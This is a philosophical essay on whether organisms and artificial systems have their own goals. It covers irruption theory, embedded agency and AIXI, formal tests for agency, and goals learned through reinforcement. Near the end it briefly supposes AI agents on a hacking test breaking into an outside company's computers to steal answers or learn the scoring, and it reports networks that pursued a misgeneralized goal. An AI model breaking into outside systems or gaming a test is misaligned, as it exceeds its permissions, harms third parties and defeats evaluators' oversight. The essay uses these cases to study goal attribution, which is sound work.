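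Irruption theory makes a prediction that experiments could contradict, which a mere appeal to slack does not. Suppose a person reaches for a cup, and a machine later stimulates the same person's nerves so that the arm makes the same movement. The theory implies that the body should be less predictable from its own earlier states during the purposeful reach. It would count against the theory if careful measurements found no difference, or found that the purposeful reach was more predictable, or if ordinary physical causes, such as heat or differences in attention, accounted for all the extra variation.

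Some existing results look unfavourable to the theory. Mark Churchland and colleagues found in 2006 that neurons in monkeys' premotor cortex fired more consistently from trial to trial as the monkeys prepared to reach, so a purpose seemed to come with less variability. Froese and colleagues could answer that irruptions happen at a smaller scale and that the body's organisation then narrows the possibilities. But if their theory allows variability to rise or fall, they need to specify where, when and by how much before anyone can test it. They also suggest that irruptions may help an organism slow its use of energy, which makes it harder to interpret a fall in entropy production. And they admit that it is difficult to separate the entropy a behaviour produces from what the rest of the body produces at the same time.

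The participation criterion is also questionable. A heater that holds a room at 20 degrees behaves measurably differently from one with its wires swapped, so the presence of a goal can make a measurable difference even though physics explains both heaters. Froese and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a difference that physiology does not already explain. This assumes that a goal cannot consist in the way physical parts are arranged, but believers in weak emergence claim that it can. If they are right, nobody could remove the goal and leave the arrangement, and the fact that the arrangement produces the behaviour does not show that the goal makes no difference.

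The axioms of Froese and colleagues are hard to reconcile with their suggestion that their criterion can be met even if physics is causally complete. If a motivation helps to cause an event that no physical state was sufficient for, physics is not causally complete. Allowing for chance does not avoid this, because they hold that the presence of a purpose makes the body more variable than its physical state implies, which changes the probabilities. They also describe agency and physiology as distinct domains that interact in a way nobody can observe, which brings their view close to the dualism that defenders of real purposes usually deny.

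### A system's own coarse description

Downward causation is the influence of a whole on its own parts. In its strong form, the whole makes its parts move in ways that the laws governing the parts would not produce. Kim objected that a whole cannot change its parts at the same moment that it depends on them, and that if it changes them a moment later, their own earlier state was already sufficient for the change.

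Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, avoid this objection by using "downward causation" in a weak sense, to mean only that a system's organisation restricts what its parts can do. This introduces no new forces. A glider in the Game of Life affects the squares in its path by determining which of their neighbours are live at each step, without altering the rule for any square.

They combine this with what they call internal coarse-graining. Hoel's measure lets an observer decide how to group states, but some groupings come from the way a system works. A motor in *E. coli* responds to how many phosphate-carrying CheY molecules bind to it, regardless of which of the cell's thousands of copies they are. Any description of the motor has to reflect this, because the detail is lost in the cell itself. Horibe and Suzuki locate agency in a loop in which a system compresses its microscopic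 details into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain those details. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, develops a similar idea, that agents are real relative to a perspective, which is the system's own.

Horibe and Suzuki illustrate the loop with another behavior of *E. coli*. When the temperature rises, the cell turns down genes it uses for respiration, as if it expected the oxygen to run out. This makes sense for a bacterium entering an animal's gut, where it meets warmth first and then a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the connection weakened as the bacteria evolved. Horibe and Suzuki treat the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that follows as an "internal gap". This gap, which a rolling stone lacks because it anticipates nothing, can lead the system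 to correct itself.

Horibe and Suzuki also describe an "external gap" between how the system works and an observer's model of it as pursuing some fixed aim. This gap is less useful for identifying agents. They concede that an observer could in theory build a model that captures the whole mechanism, and say that the system would still differ from a designed one in how its organisation arose. In that case its origin makes it an agent, whether or not there is a gap.

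It is also unclear whether internal coarse-graining separates organisms from simple regulators. The Watt governor is a pair of spinning weights that rise as a steam engine speeds up, closing the engine's valve. Horibe and Suzuki say it lacks internal coarse-graining because the coupling is direct. But the weights respond to the engine's speed and not to the position of each steam molecule, so they too ignore microscopic detail. The clearer difference from organisms is that the governor, like the heater, plays no part in making or maintaining itself.

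### Which views leave physics complete?

Agency is natural in the causal sense under any view that is compatible with either the original version of completeness or the one about probabilities.

| View | Premise it gives up | Natural in the causal sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is identical with the molecular state | Distinctness | Yes |
| Difference-making | Exclusion | Yes, if the goal depends on physical facts |
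| Effective information | Exclusion | Yes |
| Potter and Mitchell | Exclusion, and completeness in its deterministic form | Yes, if goals leave the physical probabilities unchanged |
| Irruption theory | Completeness | No |
| Horibe and Suzuki | Exclusion, by implication | Yes |

Some views give goals a causal role that is compatible with physics, because they don't treat a goal as an extra force. On these views, a cheetah's goal explains why it would have turned right if the gazelle had, but every molecule in the cheetah still moves as physics implies. To show that agents do more than this, someone would need to find a movement that contradicts physics, and nobody has found one.

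## Artificial systems made of parts without goals

Standard mathematical models of rational choice specify what an agent should do but leave out what it is made of. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same pieces as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. Their survey belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to work out mathematically what agents are and how they could reason.

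Demski and Garrabrant's main example of a dualistic model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards). AIXI considers every computer program that could produce its observations. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program that is one bit shorter counts twice as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Every environment that AIXI considers is computable, but no computer could run AIXI itself. In that sense, they write, the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring with describing this perspective as "Cartesian dualist".

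AIXI treats an agent as separate from its environment. This is a simplification, like treating a planet as a point, and using it doesn't require a belief in souls. But it leaves out the central puzzle about agents, how ordinary pieces of the world could make up something that chooses.

Dropping the simplification causes other problems. Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If she knows her own workings well enough to be certain that she will take the $5, she gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, and the usual formula for its expected value gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse case, in which an agent chooses by looking for proofs about what each action would bring. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would bring nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in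 logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

Emmy has to consider acting differently in her actual circumstances, whereas we imagine different circumstances when we say what a cheetah would have done if the gazelle had jumped right. Her problem is about how an agent should reason about itself, and a bacterium can have a goal without reasoning about itself. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

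Real artificial systems are all embedded in the world they affect. A neural network, for example, runs on physical chips. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, which are adjusted during training, then adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. No unit has a goal, but if that showed that the network has none, it would also show that bacteria and people have none. Anyone who rejects claim 3, that anything made wholly of parts without goals has no goals, therefore needs some other reason to deny that the network has goals. They also need a reason to say that it has goals, since a spreadsheet is made of simple arithmetic too.

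### Formal tests for agents

In an early attempt to supply such reasons, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two hypotheses about a system. The first is that it is a device, which turns inputs into outputs by some rule. The second is that it is an agent, which chooses outputs to reach some goal. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, then

P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

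where each M is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the behaviour beforehand.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent hypothesis covered only four goals, one for each balloon. Their device hypothesis covered about 280 trillion rules, each of which determines the triangle's next move from its last move and what is in front of it. The odds in the table follow from their results.

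| What the triangle did | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

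The test quantifies an idea from the discussion of Dennett, that a description in terms of a goal has to do better than descriptions without one. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, while the goal description "it wants to win" is very short.

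The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another, the device hypothesis was more probable than an agent hypothesis that allowed only one goal. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent hypothesis was by far the more probable. They accept that the probability is subjective in this way.

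Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that tests of this kind fail when a system has very few options. For example, a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and takes one step could follow one of four fixed rules: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. Each rule matches a goal, which is to reach the cheese, avoid it, be on the left or be on the right. If all the rules and goals start out equally likely, the hypothesis that the mouse follows a rule and the hypothesis that it pursues a goal predict its behaviour equally well, however long anyone watches. Kenton and colleagues also object that the comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

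They propose instead that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

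pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Kenton and colleagues use p = 0.75 and q = 0.9. The other rows of the table show what happens if someone changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Choice of a mouse that wants cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
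| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A clockwork mouse that always goes right does as well as a real one in the first row. In the second and third rows it still goes right, while a mouse that wants cheese changes its choice, provided it has had a chance to learn what is different, for instance through repeated trials.

This test is demanding enough to exclude a thermostat, which would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, since the designers would have designed it differently for a cooler. For the same reason, they say that a network is generally not an agent once its training has ended, but that the training process is. A bacterium whose motors responded the wrong way round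 to CheY would presumably also swim away from food without correcting itself, although natural selection might correct its descendants. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about finished networks fits today's language models less well. A language model can often change its plan in response to a message that a command now does the opposite of what it used to do, even though the model's weights stay the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' idea, and notes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

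MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, more or less competently, than by guessing. Suppose that the mouse on ordinary ground goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so

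- the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50;
- for guessing, the average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69;
- the score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal whose outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing about the cheese makes its moves equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score.

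The clockwork mouse scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. The measure therefore shows how well a proposed goal fits, and somebody still has to decide which goals to propose.

### Does frame dependence revive projection?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) question whether any test for agents can avoid such decisions. They divide Barandiaran's conditions for agency into four and argue that each one requires the observer to make a choice first. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

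| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | One could include all the layers of a network, or only the last few |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables go into the causal model | Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another |
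| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule responds to different inputs, but always gives the same response to the same input |

The third choice matters most here. Abel and colleagues point to a well-known result about inferring goals from behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome equally, so behaviour alone can never rule out that a system has such values. Ruling this out requires a further principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

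This need not imply the projection view, because velocity also depends on a frame, and nobody concludes that motion exists only in our descriptions. A passenger in a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform. Once someone has chosen the platform as the frame, they can be wrong about her speed. Goals seem to work the same way. Abel and colleagues say that one could ascribe the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees even to a broken thermostat that gives the same output whatever happens. But if someone opens a window, a working thermostat calls for more heat and a broken one does not. Anyone who has chosen room temperature as the relevant variable will find this difference.

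Physicists can also convert one frame into another, for example by adding the speed of the train. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to future work. Until someone supplies a rule, two people who draw different boundaries may just be talking about different systems. That does not make goals unreal, since different systems can have different goals, as a neutrophil and the person it belongs to do.

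Where to draw the system's boundary is a bigger problem for machines than for organisms. A cell's parts maintain one another, and this closure of constraints gives a reason to draw the boundary around them. For a language model, the boundary could enclose the weights alone, a single conversation, the model together with the software that lets it use other programs, or all of these plus the company that retrains it. These systems might have different goals, and nothing about how the model is maintained favours one boundary over the others.

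*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or by looking for goals in its internal states. It finds conceptual and technical faults in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, but faults in one measure do not show that there is nothing to measure. The paper also recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. If such behaviour does emerge there, its emergence presumably does not depend on an observer.

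Evidence can also count for or against a claim about a machine's aim. Suppose AI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities break into an outside company's computers. Investigators might ask whether the agents were trying to steal the answers or to learn how the test was scored. The two aims would lead the agents to look for different things and stop at different points, so the investigators could get the aim wrong and later discover their mistake. Someone who thinks we project aims onto machines could still call the aim a convenient summary, and the evidence would not settle whether it was the agents' own.

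### Machines that do not maintain themselves

Several biologists and philosophers hold that no current machine has goals of its own. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, and that when a machine seems to have agency, that agency belongs to the people who made the machine. They argue that an organism must find food and avoid being eaten to stay alive, makes its own chemical components, and comes from an earlier organism, while an AI system does none of this. They also ask whether the system or its creator would judge if an AI system's action had succeeded.

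In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply Barandiaran's conditions and reach a similar conclusion. They compare a language model to a talking library and argue that it is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms, and is only partly the source of its exchanges with its surroundings.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that making AI models larger will not give them agency. In his view, the agency of organisms requires a circular organisation on several levels, and the architecture of current AI is too flat for this, however sophisticated the model. He recommends dropping the term "AI agent". His argument is about how systems are organised, so nothing a language model accomplishes could refute it. For the same reason, the argument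 does not support his further claim that current methods cannot produce general intelligence, unless intelligence also requires that kind of organisation.

Present artificial systems do not maintain themselves. The weights of a language model stay intact when nobody runs it, and whether its answers are right or wrong does not directly affect the condition of its weights or chips. A company may keep the servers running because the model is useful, but then the model is more like a heart, which has a function in a larger organisation that maintains it. Having such a function does not give the model a goal.

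Some arguments that a system must maintain itself to have goals are weak. Soto and Sonnenschein hold that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, whereas software can run on different hardware. But a cheetah could have the same goal if its molecules were in a slightly different state, so software's ability to run on different chips is no evidence that it lacks goals.

The appeal to ancestry also rules out too much, because if only the offspring of organisms could be agents, there could never have been a first one.

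Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give a different reason. They say current systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and so lack true goal-directedness. That description fits a thermostat better than a trained network. Programmers decide how to score a network's outputs during training, but they do not specify what the network will try to do afterwards, and it sometimes surprises them.

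### Goals from feedback

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that training can give a machine goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the work of Fred Dretske, for whom an agent has to learn to respond to something in its surroundings. A bird tries pecking at red pellets, finds them tasty and comes to peck at them selectively. An internal state that indicates red pellets now causes the pecking, and it does so because it indicates them. A thermostat also has an internal state that causes its output, but an engineer connected the two, so it does not qualify. (Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, as Dretske knew about networks that learn.)

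Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each training image, an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make the correct label more likely next time. AlexNet learned to respond selectively to pandas, for instance, so by Dretske's standard it is an agent. But it has a function only in the way a heart does, and isn't trying to achieve anything.

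He thinks that reinforcement learning adds what is missing. The system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its outputs affect what it encounters next. To do well, it has to learn to take actions because of what they make possible later, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour. One common method keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow each action and, after the action, corrects it in the direction of

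R + γQ′ − Q.

R is the reward just received, Q′ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the system always makes the full correction. It can press button A for a reward of 1, or button B, which gives no reward but opens a door to a room where pressing button C gives a reward of 10.

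1. The system tries A, and its estimate for A rises to 1.
2. It happens to try B and then C. The estimate for C rises to 10, but the estimate for B is still 0, because the system had not yet learned about C when it pressed B.
3. It tries B again. The correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for B rises to 9.

From then on it prefers B to A, although B has never brought an immediate reward. It presses B because of what B leads to, so by Butlin's standard, getting the reward in the second room is a goal and pressing B is a means to it.

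Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of a text. The text supplies the right answer each time, as labels did for AlexNet, and in both cases the model's guess has no effect on what comes next. Many developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. If Butlin's standard is right, only this second kind of training could give a model goals.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, disputes that the kind of training matters so much. Reinforcement learning lets trainers encourage behaviour they could not demonstrate themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. If they could demonstrate it, they could train the robot on examples instead. The post therefore treats the use of reinforcement as only weak evidence that a system thinks like an agent. Butlin can reply that his concern is why the system came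 to behave as it does, not what it can learn. The objection still leads to an awkward case in which two networks behave the same way but only one learned from rewards.

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025) avoids this problem because it doesn't require a system to learn in order to have a goal. Like Dennett, Dung holds that a system has a goal if ascribing it helps us predict or control the system, and he regards the pattern that makes this possible as objective. A pocket calculator has no goals by this test because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. A chess program does have goals, and so does a large language model, to which Dung ascribes the goal of predicting text accurately. Having goals is one of five dimensions by which he compares agents. The others are autonomy and planning, for which learning from feedback matters, and the abilities to affect the world without help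 and to act for reasons.

Dung rated language models very low on affecting the world, at least when they have no additional tools, since they only produce text for people to read. A model with tools that let it run programs doesn't need a person to carry out each action. His scheme can account for this difference because it allows one system to be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. But it will not satisfy those who want to know whether the goals are the system's own. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to views of this kind. They argue that if an observer can establish agency just by finding a state that a system prefers, we can no longer distinguish norms that come from inside the system from those that a user imposes. They do not think this distinction alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

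### Two verdicts on a trained network

The selected-effect account and the organisational account usually have the same implications for organisms, but different ones for trained networks. Training changes a single network so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely, rather than selecting among parents and offspring. Butlin treats histories of learning and selection as two sources of standards. If he is right, we can extend the selected-effect account to training.

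| System | Selected-effect account, extended to training | Organisational account |
|---|---|---|
| A network that learned from rewards to win a game | Its goal is to win | No goal, because winning does nothing to maintain it |
| A network that has the same weights by coincidence | No goal | No goal |
| A network that learned to copy the first one's moves | Its function is to copy; it is unclear whether it has the goal of winning | No goal |
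| A machine with no history of training or selection that rebuilds its own parts and seeks the energy to do so | No goal | Its goal is to keep itself going |

The second network is a version of Swampman, and nobody will ever come across one. The third is common, because developers often train a small network to imitate a larger one so that they can use less computing power. The small network may make the same moves as the original, including sacrifices that bring an advantage only ten moves later, although it never received a reward for winning. One could say that it inherits the original's goal. If so, a network can have a goal without having learned from the effects of its own actions, and Butlin's distinction between the two kinds of training becomes less important.

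Extending the selected-effect account also raises the same difficulty as the insects that lay their eggs on cars. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training networks to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the networks often ran past it to the end. During training, running to the end had always meant reaching the coin, so the rewards had reinforced both. The training history therefore does not settle whether a network that misses the coin has failed. The experiment does show that a network that ran past the coin was not trying to get it, because otherwise it would have turned back.

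Intrinsic goals are also harder to separate from derived ones when a system has learned its behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers a vocabulary for "user-relative and delegated agency", in which an AI system acts on behalf of a person. That suits a system whose user supplies the goal, but it fits a sheepdog less well. Breeders chose the dog's ancestors because they herded sheep, so its urge to herd comes from other people's purposes. Yet the urge is now the dog's own, and it may try to herd children when nobody wants it to. A network that runs past the coin is similar. Langosco and colleagues designed its training but did not intend its goal to be reaching the end of the level, so they cannot have given it that goal in the way a person sets a thermostat's goal by turning a dial.
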